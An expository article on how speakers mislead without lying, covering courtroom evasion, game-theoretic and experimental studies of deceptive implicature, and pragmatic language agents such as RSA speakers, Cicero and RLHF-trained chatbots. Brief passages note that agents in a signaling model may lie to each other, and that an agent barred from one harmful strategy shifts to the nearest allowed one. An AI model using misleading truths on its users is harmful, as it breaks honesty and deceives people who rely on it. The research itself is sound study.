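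When people's interests coincide, leaving a "no" unsaid is usually harmless. Suppose a customer asks for two tickets in the dress circle and the clerk says, "I can give you two tickets together in the stalls." This implies that the dress circle has none left. A plain "no" would have been less helpful, so the customer has no reason to be suspicious that the clerk didn't say it.

Asher and Lascarides generalise from this example in a second model, which replaces the numbers with default rules about what people prefer. They prove that their versions of Grice's principles hold when the participants' preferences normally align, and that the principles imply this alignment. In these conversations, implicatures are normally safe and credible. Grice's theory becomes a special case that is convenient for hearers, who can ignore many of the things the speaker might have said.

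The second model also describes the questioner's mistake. Someone who learns that an animal is a bird can reasonably assume that it flies, but should check that it isn't a penguin if a lot depends on the answer. Similarly, the questioner could reasonably assume that Bronston was answering him, but should have revised that assumption once he considered that Bronston hadn't said "no".

### Is the appearance of cooperation enough?

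A follower of Grice can reply that Asher and Lascarides ask for too much cooperation, since Grice had something weaker in mind than adopting the other person's aims. In his example, two people mending a car need to share only the immediate aim of getting it mended, and each may intend to drive off without the other.

The philosopher Mitchell Green suggested in 1995 that asking a question is enough to give a conversation a purpose, which is that the other person should answer it fully if they can. Asher and Lascarides ask whose purpose this is if the other person doesn't want to answer. But perhaps nobody has to adopt it sincerely. Bronston wanted to look like a witness who was answering the question. To understand him, the questioner had to recognise how he was presenting himself but didn't have to trust him.

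The U.S. Supreme Court described similar reasoning in a footnote. A questioner may assume that a competent witness doesn't usually reply with irrelevant remarks. Bronston's answer about his company's account is relevant to a question about his own accounts only if he is also denying that he had one, so the questioner concludes that he is. This inference assumes that the witness is making sense, but not that he is helpful or honest.

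Asher and Lascarides consider a similar proposal, in which the questioner recognises that Bronston intends to be taken as answering. They ask how the questioner recognises this, and conclude that he must rely on norms of discourse. But they define a rhetorically cooperative remark as one we would expect from a fully cooperative speaker. Applying this definition requires knowing what a cooperative speaker would say, which is what Grice's theory was meant to explain. The two sides may therefore disagree only about whether hearers work this out on each occasion or follow a rule already part of the language.

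The appearance of cooperation still doesn't explain why some implicatures are easier to deny than others. "The company had an account" and "Only my company had an account" both look like a cooperative witness's way of saying "no". A follower of Grice also needs something like the safety test to explain why Bronston could deny having meant "no" by the first but not by the second.

### Conversations with a jury

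The Supreme Court said that the remedy for an evasive answer was to ask another question. A signaling game can't represent that follow-up question, because the game ends when the hearer responds to a single message. *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* (Asher, Paul and Venant 2016) therefore introduced a model in which a conversation can go on indefinitely.

In a message exchange game, two players take turns. Each turn consists of one or more remarks, together with their links to one another and to earlier remarks. The model keeps track of who said what, because a lawyer who says that Bronston had an account hasn't committed Bronston to anything. If V₀ and V₁ are the moves available to the two players, the game is

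((V₀ ∪ V₁)^∞, J)

The first part is the set of all possible conversations, finite or infinite. J is the jury, which decides which conversations count as a win for each player. The jury can be an actual jury, the audience of a political debate, or the speakers themselves, although each speaker may be biased in their own favor.

Asher, Hunter and Paul, in *Games in linguistics*, illustrate the idea with a television interview from December 2016. Jake Tapper of CNN asked Mike Pence, the incoming US vice-president, whether he had known about a request for security clearance for the son of Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's choice for national security adviser. Pence kept avoiding the question, and each time Tapper pointed this out and asked again. Tapper never got a direct answer, but Pence eventually implied quite strongly that he had known. Bronston's questioner could have used the same strategy.

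A player can also seek a commitment without asking for it directly. In the film *The Princess Bride*, Westley, disguised as a pirate, wants to find out whether Buttercup loves the prince she is engaged to. He asks, "So you think your dearest love will save you?" A simple "no" would only mean that the prince won't save her, so she has to object to the words "dearest love" separately, which reveals that she doesn't love him.

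Nobody can say in advance how many turns a player will need, because the opponent may always find another way to avoid the question. Real juries don't wait forever, so Asher and colleagues have the jury in their model score each turn as it happens. If later turns count for less, the jury can pick a winner after a limited number of turns.

Different juries can reach different verdicts on the same conversation. In 2008 reporters asked Cullen Sheehan, the spokesman for Senator Norm Coleman of Minnesota, about claims that someone else had bought suits for the senator. Sheehan replied, "The Senator has reported every gift he has ever received," and repeated this sentence in response to further questions. Asher and Lascarides had treated his reply as a refusal to engage with the question, but a sympathetic listener could take it as an indirect "no".

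Asher and colleagues work out how two juries would respond to three of these questions. Sheehan can answer each with "yes" or "no", or repeat his sentence. The first jury thinks he is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. It expects an honest spokesman to say "no" to one of the three questions, with each equally likely. It thinks a dishonest one is equally likely to say "yes" at the first, second or third question, or not at all. The second jury supports Sheehan's party and is 70% sure that he is honest. It expects an honest spokesman to keep repeating himself most of the time, and a dishonest one to say "yes" by the third question.

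| Times Sheehan has repeated the sentence | First jury's belief that he is honest | Second jury's belief that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 47% | 78% |
| 2 | 40% | 87% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |

The juries' beliefs also affect how they understand him. The first jury increasingly hears evasion, while the second hears a man correcting reporters who refuse to accept his answer. Each interpretation makes the jury more confident of the belief that led to it.

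The juries end up so far apart mainly because they disagree about what an honest person does under pressure. Even starting from 70%, the second jury's belief that Sheehan was honest would fall to 67%, then 61%, then zero if it had the first jury's expectations about how spokesmen behave. Asher and colleagues chose the juries' expectations to illustrate the model and didn't measure them in real audiences.

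Asher and Paul (2018), in *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation*, argue that two such juries could settle their differences by talking if both wanted to know the truth. If one mainly wants to see the senator defended, it has no reason to change its mind.

Asher and Paul also apply the model to dog whistles, remarks that convey something extra to listeners with particular beliefs. Their example is a remark by the French nationalist politician Marion Le Pen that France, once the eldest daughter of the Catholic Church, was becoming the little niece of Islam. They think that listeners with certain beliefs about France and Islam will hear a racist message, while others may hear only an odd comment about religious change. The speaker can always claim to have meant only what the second group heard. This denial is possible because the extra meaning depends on who is listening, whereas Bronston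 could deny his implicature because his words had another possible link to the question.

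## How can a speaker mislead without saying anything false?

A man comes home from a weekend in Las Vegas, where he won $2,000 at poker but lost $4,500 at blackjack and on slot machines. His wife, who knows he has had a gambling problem, asks whether he gambled. If he answers "I won $2,000 playing poker", he is telling the truth, but she will probably think he came out ahead. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues asked 96 students how they would reply in this situation and six others like it (*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, 2017). The students chose the full truth 37% of the time and a misleading truth equally often. They chose an uninformative remark 15% of the time and an outright lie 10%.

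It isn't obvious why a misleading truth works. The wife concludes that her husband came out ahead because a husband who wanted to inform her would have mentioned any losses. But if she knows that he would rather hide them, she can't conclude anything from his leaving them out. If he realises this, he has no reason to bring up the poker. *Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) describes this as a general puzzle. When both sides know that their interests conflict, a rational hearer won't fall for a misleading implicature, so a rational speaker won't try one.

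### Limited reasoning and hidden motives

One answer is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Franke, Tikitu de Jager and Robert van Rooij developed a level-k model of this in *Relevance in cooperation and conflict* (2012). Like Cai and Wang's, it starts at level 0 with a truthful speaker and a trusting hearer. A level-1 speaker misleads that hearer. A level-2 hearer expects this, but doesn't expect a double bluff, in which the speaker tells the truth because he expects the hearer to disbelieve it. When their interests are completely opposed, the bluffs can continue through ever higher levels. A speaker succeeds if he correctly guesses how many steps ahead the hearer reasons.

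To be misled by an implicature, a hearer has to consider what a cooperative speaker would have said, but not whether the actual speaker is cooperating. If the wife took her husband's words only literally, they wouldn't mislead her, because winning at poker is compatible with losing at blackjack.

A speaker can also mislead a hearer who reasons perfectly but doesn't know what the speaker wants. Suppose that in the exam game a teacher wants to inform the colleague with probability h. Otherwise the teacher wants the colleague to think that some students failed, and says "some" whatever happened. If a full pass and a partial pass are equally likely, then

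H(only some | "some") = 1 / (2 − h)

If nine teachers in ten want to inform, the colleague who hears "some" is 91% sure that not everyone passed. This confidence is justified, because 91% of the teachers who say "some" do have a student who failed. A teacher whose students all passed can mislead the colleague by saying "some" because most other teachers are honest. If only half of teachers want to inform, the colleague's confidence falls to 67%, and if none do, it stays at 50%.

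### When speakers know how the hearer will respond

Franke and colleagues tested whether people can use implicatures against an opponent. They recruited 103 people online for a card game. In each round, the participant saw one card with a green border and one with a red border, and completed the sentence "The green card is the card where..." for a partner who couldn't see the borders. In the cooperative version, the participant wanted the partner to pick the green card. In the competitive versions, the participant wanted the partner to pick the red card, and both knew this. Participants believed that their partner was another person, but it was a program.

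In one round, every object on the green card was a key and some were pink, while every object on the red card was pink and some were keys. "Some of the objects are keys" was therefore true of both cards but suggested the red one. Other rounds used numerals, as in "Five of the objects are blue". A third kind used ad hoc scales, in which the stronger alternative comes only from the context. For example, "All of the objects in the top row are kites" suggests that the same isn't true of the bottom row. In rounds with "all" and "none", a participant could indicate the red card only by lying.

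Participants first played 18 practice rounds and saw how the partner responded. A naive opponent always picked the card that the participant had described, and a strategic opponent always picked the other one. The experimenters counted participants as having learned the partner's behavior if they made the best choice in at least half of the practice rounds. All 39 participants in the cooperative version met this standard, compared with 19 of 33 against the naive opponent and 19 of 31 against the strategic one.

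In the main game, those who had learned their opponent's strategy mostly chose the winning description. They described the red card to the naive opponent and, as a double bluff, the green one to the strategic opponent. Afterwards they judged whether their opponent would accept sentences such as "Some trouts are fish", which is literally true but implies that other trouts aren't fish. Of the 70 people in the main analysis, 25 expected their opponent to reject most such sentences, and so to draw implicatures. The other 45 expected a more literal opponent. The table compares how often participants chose the winning description with how often they did so in the "all" and "none" rounds.

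| Partner | Numerals | "Some" | Ad hoc scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | As often | Less often | Least often |
| Naive opponent | As often | Less often, but only if they expected a literal partner | Less often, but only if they expected a literal partner |
| Strategic opponent | As often | Less often, but only if they expected a literal partner | Less often |

The result for numerals may have nothing to do with implicature. If "five" means "exactly five", saying that a card with seven blue objects has five is a lie. Franke and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite earlier research in which people judged false numerals to be lies but were undecided about "some". The evidence that people mislead without lying therefore comes from "some" and the ad hoc scales.

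Participants did better against the strategic opponent, even though a double bluff takes more reasoning. Once they had worked out the double bluff, they only had to describe the green card every time, as they would for a friend. Against the naive opponent, they had to keep resisting the urge to describe it.

The main analysis leaves out the 26 people in the competitive versions who didn't learn their opponent's strategy. Some of them may have understood the game and varied their descriptions on purpose, which is sensible against an opponent who might adapt. The experiment therefore shows that people can mislead with implicatures when they know how the hearer will respond, but not how often they would try it on a hearer who might be wary. In two earlier experiments, hearers relied on implicatures less when they knew the speaker was an opponent. In one, they treated both the speaker's statements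 and the implicatures as true about half the time, much as the puzzle would lead us to expect.

An earlier experiment by Mol, Verbrugge and Hendriks used the board game Mastermind, in which players try to guess each other's secret sequence of four colours. After each guess, the other player has to choose a description from a list to report how many colours were right. A player who wants to win has reason to make an opponent's good guess sound worse than it was. Some players tended to choose weaker quantifiers than the facts allowed.

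### Trusting and suspicious hearers

In the experiments by Ransom and colleagues, participants played a pirate who wants to keep an explorer away from buried treasure. The pirate and the explorer both see four maps, one of them genuine, and the pirate has to mark a few places that really contain treasure. A helpful hint rules out the three false maps, while an uninformative one fits all four equally well. A misleading hint closely resembles one of the false maps but is also consistent with the genuine one.

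A misleading hint may have to give the listener some useful information, because it can rule out other false maps. The more maps such a hint ruled out, the less often participants chose it.

In the first experiment, 120 students learned how many of the six possible hint-givers in the crew were deceivers, which the explorer supposedly knew too. Whether there was one deceiver or five made no clear difference to the hints the students chose. In the second, the experimenters told participants directly whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 people in the analysis chose misleading hints much more often when the explorer trusted them, and shifted to uninformative ones when the explorer was suspicious. Speakers evidently adjust to suspicion when they know about it, but may not infer it on their own.

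Uninformative hints were the most popular overall in both experiments, but in the Las Vegas example and others like it, people preferred to mislead. This may be because an uninformative reply can arouse suspicion. A gambler who answers his wife's question by asking where they should go for dinner has more or less admitted that he lost money.

Ransom and colleagues explain this with a model similar to RSA, in which the speaker chooses messages by

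S(m | t) ∝ H(t | m)^α

Here α represents the speaker's motives. A speaker with a positive α prefers messages that help the hearer find the truth, one with a negative α prefers messages that hide it, and one with an α of zero chooses at random. Suppose that in the exam game all the students passed and the colleague takes words literally. The teacher says "all" two-thirds of the time when α is 1, as in ordinary RSA, but "some" two-thirds of the time when α is −1.

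The hearer has to infer α and the truth together. A trusting explorer thinks the pirate is either helpful or careless. A hint that closely matches one map looks carefully chosen, which suggests the pirate is being helpful and makes the explorer more confident in that map. An explorer who is sure the pirate is an opponent doesn't reason this way, so the pirate does better to give away as little as possible. The model predicts the direction of the experimental results, but Ransom and colleagues didn't test its quantitative fit.

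### Why don't people simply lie?

Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, compared lies with evasions in three experiments with 3,615 people. A wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments stopped at random, and the hearer had to guess the colour. The hearer earned more for a correct guess, but the speaker earned more whenever the hearer guessed red. The speaker saw the colour 70% of the time. One who had seen blue could either tell the truth or send a single deceptive message, which differed between groups:

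- a direct lie that the colour was red
- a claim not to know the colour
- a statement that red had been more likely than blue, which was true of the wheel
- silence

When speakers hadn't seen the colour, they automatically sent their group's evasive message, so a hearer who received it couldn't tell whether the speaker was hiding something.

Speakers deceived less often if they had to lie directly than if they could use the partial truth or stay silent, even though they expected lies to be, if anything, more persuasive. Hearers did guess red more often after a lie. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that speakers find lying psychologically harder than evasion. The difference between lies and evasions shrank when speakers knew that the hearer would find out what they had done, so part of the difficulty comes from how the speaker will look. Even when they knew they would be found out, speakers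 deceived more often with the partial truth than with a lie.

Alempaki and colleagues think that hearers took the messages at face value. Lies were more persuasive than evasion, but this is weak evidence, because a rational hearer who expected deception to be equally frequent with both would also find "red" more convincing. Six of the wheel's 20 segments led to a truthful "red", and five led to an evasive message from an uninformed speaker when the colour was red. But hearers also guessed red more often after the partial truth than after silence or a claim of ignorance. This difference seems to come from the wording, because the odds were the same for all three and hearers thought speakers equally likely to deceive with each.

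### Lying, deception and damage

The economist Joel Sobel, who developed the model of the biased job applicant with Vincent Crawford, later proposed definitions for these kinds of dishonesty. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019), a message is a lie if the speaker believes its accepted meaning is false. The speaker's intentions and the effect on the hearer don't matter, so an ironic remark typically counts as a lie.

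Whether a message is deceptive depends on what the hearer will believe and on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose the truth is t. A message m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the hearer would consider t possible, such that

H(· | m) = p × H(· | n) + (1 − p) × F

Here p is less than 1, and F is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no probability. The hearer's beliefs after m are therefore a mix of the beliefs n would have produced and false ones. Suppose a teacher says "some" when everyone passed, in a community where nine in ten teachers want to inform. The colleague then gives the truth a probability of 9%, whereas "all" would have made it 100%. "Some" is true but deceptive, with p equal to 0.09.

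A lie doesn't have to be deceptive. If everyone who writes references exaggerates and every employer allows for it, the references contain lies but deceive nobody. A hearer who ignores everything the speaker says can't be deceived either. Sobel also defines damage, which occurs when another message would have led the hearer to a better decision. Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission considers a practice deceptive only if it materially affects consumers.

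An alternative would be to compare the hearer's beliefs before and after the message. The difference matters in an example from the blogger Zack Davis's *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* A firefly enters a new area, which has a one-third chance of containing a mate and a one-sixth chance of containing a predator, and is otherwise empty. Potential mates flash a signal, predators have evolved to imitate it, and the fireflies have adapted to this. A firefly that sees the flash "believes" that there is a two-thirds chance of a mate and a one-third chance of a predator. A predator's flash therefore doubles the probability that the firefly assigns to the truth, from one-sixth to one-third, and the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that it is therefore not deceptive.

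Under Sobel's definition, whether a predator deceives a firefly by imitating a mate's flash depends on the predator's other signals. If it can only flash or stay dark, and darkness means that the area is empty, the imitation isn't deceptive, because staying dark would leave the firefly certain that there was no predator. The imitation would be deceptive if the predator also had a flash that fireflies would recognise as its own.

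Davis prefers an idea from Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who define a signal's meaning by the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. On this view, the flash means "mate" even when a predator uses it. Misleading implicatures fit this description well. Hearers learn to interpret "some" as "not all" from speakers who want to inform them, and other speakers exploit this. If too many do, as in the exam game when h approaches zero, "some" no longer conveys anything beyond its literal meaning.

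### Separate costs for lying and deceiving

A law or a company can punish people for saying false things, for causing false beliefs, or for both. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study the difference with a model in which each has its own cost. Suppose a manager reports on a company's value, t, and wants investors to think it is as high as possible. The accounting rules can't capture the value exactly. A report that is true by the rules would be t + x, where x is a random error that the manager knows and investors don't. If the manager knows t exactly, the payoff from reporting r is

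b − (c/2) × (r − t − x)² − (e/2) × (b − t)²

where b is what investors believe the value to be after reading the report. The cost of lying, c, applies to the distance between the report and what the rules prescribe. The cost of deceiving, e, applies to the distance between what investors believe and what the manager knows.

Investors know that managers exaggerate, so they subtract the average exaggeration from the report. They then multiply the result by a number β, which measures how strongly they respond. Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which reports and beliefs both follow straight-line rules like this, and find that β is the positive solution of

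eβ² + (cΔ − eλ)β − c = 0

The parameter λ measures how well the manager knows the value, with 1 meaning perfect knowledge. Δ is the variance of a report that follows the rules exactly, divided by the variance of the value itself. Suppose λ is 1 and Δ is 2, so the error in the rules varies as much as the value does. With c at 1 and no cost of deceiving (e = 0), the equation becomes 2β − 1 = 0, and β is 0.50. If e is 4, the equation becomes 4β² − 2β − 1 = 0, and β rises to 0.81.

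The average exaggeration is β/c if x averages zero. The table also shows the variance remaining in investors' estimates, which starts at 1, and the manager's average loss from both costs.

| Cost of lying (c) | Cost of deceiving (e) | Investors' response (β) | Average exaggeration | Remaining uncertainty | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
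| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.98 | 9.76 | 0.001 | 4.81 |

When lying lowers the manager's payoff but deceiving doesn't, the manager follows the rules apart from a fixed exaggeration, and so passes on all of the error x. If deceiving also lowers the payoff, the manager has a reason to correct for this error, and when e is 4 only 28% of it remains in the report. Investors then respond more strongly because reports are more reliable. The manager has more to gain from exaggerating and does it more, but investors expect this and aren't misled.

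In this equilibrium, a true report can mislead investors more than an exaggerated one. Suppose the company's value is 1, the error is zero, c is 1, and e is 4. The manager reports 1.98, and investors conclude the value is 0.95. If the manager had truthfully reported 1, they would have subtracted the usual exaggeration and concluded the value was only 0.15.

Raising the cost of lying from 1 to 4 nearly eliminates the exaggeration but also makes reports less informative, because the manager follows imperfect rules more closely. Lowering it to 0.1 makes reports almost perfectly informative, but the exaggeration and the manager's resulting loss become so large that a manager would probably refuse to report at all. Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend a very high cost of deceiving and a moderate cost of lying, which would be 1 with these numbers, to get nearly full information with the smallest loss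 to the speaker. They also show that adding a penalty for reports that are both false and deceptive can bring the speaker's average loss close to zero. They don't intend this penalty as a literal system of fines, because their formula sometimes produces a reward instead.

### What happens if only false statements are punished?

A rule that punishes only false statements corresponds to setting e to zero. In this model, a larger fine then reduces exaggeration but doesn't help investors learn more. With the numbers above, half of their original uncertainty remains however large the fine is.

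The model also leaves out the problem that speakers can usually choose what to mention. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Davis criticises the personal rule of never saying anything literally false. He borrows the idea from AI safety that forbidding an intelligent agent one harmful strategy leads it to the nearest one still allowed. Someone who has strong reasons to deceive but refuses to lie may become good at misleading people while still feeling honest.

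Davis takes an example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government research institute wants to discredit a new alloy that is better than steel. The institute announces that after heavy use "a sudden fissure may appear", and that an unknown molecular reaction "cannot be entirely discounted". Davis imagines the scientist who drafted this checking that each sentence was literally true. A suspicious reader could infer that the institute had found nothing worse, as in the weak evidence effect. But most people trust a scientific institute, so they are misled, like the colleague who believes a misleading teacher because most teachers are honest.

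Davis accepts that a rule against lying has some value, because an enemy who can only select harmful truths is more limited than one who can also lie. In experiments by Alempaki and colleagues, hearers were less easily persuaded by evasions than by lies, which favours such a rule. But speakers evaded more often than they lied, and the researchers calculate that evasions can sometimes do more harm overall.

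Punishing deception directly is harder than punishing falsehood. A court would have to establish what the speaker knew and what the hearer came to believe. Bertomeu and Cheynel assume that the penalty depends on exactly these two things. A court might also punish honest witnesses whose answers misled someone by accident, which was one of the Supreme Court's worries in the Bronston case.

The model's results also assume that hearers allow for exaggeration. Many of the buyers in Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz's experiment didn't, and paid too much. With c at 1 and e at 4, an investor who took reports at face value would overestimate companies by 0.81 on average. When hearers are this trusting, penalizing false statements is more useful than it is in the model, and tolerating exaggeration is riskier.

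### Steering a cautious player with true statements

A speaker can also influence someone by truthfully revealing what he is going to do. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a player, A, who doesn't try to predict the opponent, B, and chooses whatever has the best worst case. In their simplest example, A goes left or right and B then chooses between two outcomes. A's payoffs are:

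| A's move | One outcome | The other outcome | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Without any information about B's plans, A goes right. B then chooses the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2. But B would get 3 if A went left and B chose the outcome worth 2 to A. B therefore announces, truthfully, that B would choose that outcome if A went left. The worst case for A on the left is now 2, which is better than the worst case of 1 on the right, so A goes left. The announcement raises the payoff A can be sure of from 1 to 2, but lowers the payoff A actually gets from 3 to 2.

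This doesn't always work. If the two payoffs on the left were swapped, B's announcement would leave A with a worst case of 0 on the left, and A would still go right. In a longer game with two options at every turn, B can bring about only some of the outcomes, such as four of the 16 in one example. But Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if each player moves n times, B never needs more than n announcements to bring about any outcome reachable by this method. If each player moves ten times, the game has over a million outcomes, and B needs at most ten announcements to bring about any of the reachable ones.

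B's announcement is true and gives A no false belief, but it is damaging in Sobel's sense, because A would have done better if B had said nothing. If B had also revealed what would happen on the right, A would have gone right and received 3. Being cautious doesn't protect A, because A prepares for the worst without asking why B described only one side.

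## Can the models be built into agents that talk to other agents?

A program can choose its words as an RSA speaker does, whether it talks to people or to other programs. To do so, it needs a way to generate candidate utterances, a model of how the hearer will interpret them, and a way to score the results. The modeller supplies all three by hand in the exam game, but someone building a working agent (a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) needs another source for them.

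### One exchange between two agents

*How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) describes two agents in front of two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. At every step, each agent either opens a door or listens. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 60% of the time and from the wrong side 40%, independently of what its partner hears. If the agents open the same door together, each gains 20 for the gold or loses 50 for the tiger. If they open different doors, each loses 100.

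Suppose agents A and B have each listened once and heard a growl from the left. Each now assigns a probability of 0.6 to the tiger being on the left, but neither knows what the other heard. B can keep quiet, report 0.6 or report something false. For each option, B predicts what A would believe and then do, and what payoff B would get. Because both agents have the same payoffs, B gains by helping A locate the tiger, so it reports 0.6.

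A works out from B's figure that B must have heard one growl from the left, rather than simply adopting the figure. A has now heard two growls from the left, which makes three in all, so its probability rises to 0.77. The table continues the exchange on the assumption that every growl comes from the left and both agents report truthfully.

| Step | B's message to A | Growls from the left that A can count | A's probability that the tiger is on the left |
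|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | "0.60" | 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | "0.77" | 5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | "0.88" | 7 | 0.94 |

B's message of 0.77 partly reflects a growl that A had reported to B. A keeps track of how B reached its figure, so it doesn't count that growl again. If A had treated the message as three new growls, it would have reached 0.94 one step too early. An agent that opens a door while its partner is still listening gains only 9 for the gold and loses 101 for the tiger, so opening the right-hand door alone would lose 3.8 on average at 0.88 and gain 2.9 at 0.94. A opens the door at step 5, but without messages it would have had to wait until step 8.

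In this approach, a message is an action that changes another agent's beliefs instead of the physical world. The agent plans its messages and other actions together, and a message is valuable if it leads to better actions later.

The agents are also free to lie. If A suspects that B has different payoffs, it must consider that B may have heard a growl from the right but reported 0.6 to make A open the tiger's door. A can compare B's messages with what it hears itself, and mismatches make it more likely that B is not a friend. Gmytrasiewicz outlines this case but leaves the details for later work.

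### Speakers that learn from data

The agents at the doors exchange only probabilities. To talk in ordinary sentences, an agent has to know what words mean, and early RSA models relied on a lexicon that researchers wrote by hand. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (Monroe and Potts, 2015) trained an RSA speaker on people's descriptions of furniture and faces, so that it learned the lexicon from data. The speaker also picked up human habits that ordinary RSA can't explain, such as including the redundant word "man" in "the man with the beard" when everyone in view is a man.

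Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, extended the method to free-form sentences. Their program is given two cartoon scenes and must describe one so that a person can pick it out. They trained two neural networks on captions that people had written for one scene at a time. One network writes captions, and the other predicts which scene a caption describes from its literal meaning. The program draws 100 captions from the first network and scores them with the second.

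In one pair of scenes, both owls wear hats but only one sits in a tree. The numbers below are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Candidate | Chance that the caption writer produces it | Chance that the literal hearer picks the right scene | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The owl is wearing a hat" | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "The owl is sitting in the tree" | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "Tree owl tree in is" | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

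The combined score is S₀(m | t)^λ × H₀(t | m)^(1−λ), where S₀ is the caption writer, H₀ is the literal hearer and λ is 0.02. If λ were zero, a garbled string could score highest, because the hearer network may respond well to strings that no person would use. Andreas and Klein found that this small weight on the caption writer was enough to make the sentences fluent.

People picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method and 64% when the program used the caption writer alone. In development tests, accuracy rose from 66% with one candidate to 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Andreas and Klein also trained a network to imitate the finished program without comparing candidates. It reached only 69% on the same tests, possibly because it was too small or most of its training examples were too easy.

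Most of this early work was about speakers, but *Colors in Context* (2017) applies the same kind of reasoning to neural hearers.

### Cicero and the consensus game

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately and then move simultaneously. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero, an agent that plays the game, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero uses the conversation to estimate what the other players believe and intend. It plans its own moves and the moves it seeks from the player it is addressing, and a language model then writes messages that fit this plan. Filters discard messages that make no sense or would damage Cicero's position. Unlike Andreas and Klein's program, Cicero mostly compares plans rather than possible wordings. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top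 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a signaling game to reconcile a language model's answers with its evaluations of them. A model may give one answer to a question and then reject that answer when asked whether it is correct. In the game, the model plays both speaker and hearer. A random draw determines whether the speaker must give a correct or an incorrect answer, the speaker picks one from a fixed list, and the hearer guesses which kind it is. Both get 1 if the guess is right.

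Like the exam game, this one has a swapped equilibrium. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the speaker could use "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect, and the hearer would understand perfectly. Jacob and colleagues steer the players away from it by penalizing strategies that stray far from the model's original probabilities. Those probabilities do the job that literal meaning does in IBR. After many rounds of adjustment the speaker's strategy approaches

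S(m | v) ∝ S₀(m | v) × exp(H(v | m) / 2λ)

where v is "correct" or "incorrect", S₀ is the original speaker, H(v | m) is the average chance that the hearer guesses v, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

On a set of hard school science questions, a small model of the time improved from 47% to 58%. Most of this gain came from comparing how likely the model was to give each answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one. That comparison alone raised the score to 56.5%, without the search for an equilibrium. The two players use the same model, so the game can make its answers more consistent but can't give it knowledge it lacks.

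### Bounded pragmatic speakers

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, gives the recipe a general form:

S(m | z) ∝ S_base(m | z) × H(z | m)

Here z is the intention that the speaker wants the hearer to recognise, S_base is a base speaker that proposes utterances, and H is the speaker's model of the hearer. An ideal speaker would have a perfect copy of the hearer and enough time to try every utterance. A bounded speaker can fail because S_base doesn't propose the best utterance, because H is wrong, or because the search takes too long. To test whether H is wrong, a designer can ask a person to rank the agent's candidate utterances instead. If the results improve a lot, the candidates were good enough and the problem was H.

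Nguyen argues that many chatbots already have this form, because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. A penalty, β, keeps it close to the original model, S₀. If the training worked perfectly, the result would be

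S(m | z) ∝ S₀(m | z) × exp(R(m) / β)

where R is the predicted rating. This is Nguyen's formula with the rating in place of the hearer. The chatbot doesn't need to compare candidates every time it speaks, because the training has already built the comparison in. But a rating is a poor model of a hearer. It predicts how well an utterance serves its purpose, and doesn't predict what a disappointed hearer would conclude instead.

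Other designers keep the steps separate. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems based on RSA. The first advises people on what to say in a difficult situation. It generates candidate remarks, writes profiles of the likely audience, simulates how each group would react and recommends the best remark. People preferred its suggestions to those of simpler versions. The second plays Wavelength, a party game in which a clue has to show where a hidden point lies on a scale, such as from cold to hot. It generates clues and uses separate calls to the language model to estimate where a hearer would place each one. This method improved the play of many language models.

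The same method can make an agent's behaviour easier to follow. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an agent explaining its plan keeps a model of what an observer believes about it. The agent first mentions the planned action that would most increase the probability the observer assigns to the true plan.

### Several speakers and one hearer

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) extends the bounded pragmatic speaker to a team. Three agents called Directors have to get a fourth, the Builder, to assemble a structure of coloured blocks on a three-by-three grid. Each Director sees the target from only one side, so none knows the whole design. A long block can look short to a Director who sees only its end. In each of 20 turns, one to three Directors send messages, and the Builder then places a block, removes one or asks for clarification.

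A good message in this game depends on what the other Directors say. Nath and colleagues therefore replace the single hearer with a joint one, who combines all the messages:

H(z | m₁, m₂, m₃) ∝ exp(λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃)

Here Rᵢ measures how much Director i's message advances the building, and λᵢ is its weight. The best team strategy provably multiplies this by what each Director's base speaker would propose. The team can fail even if every message is sensible by itself. For example, three Directors might each ask the Builder to remove a different block when the Builder can follow only one request.

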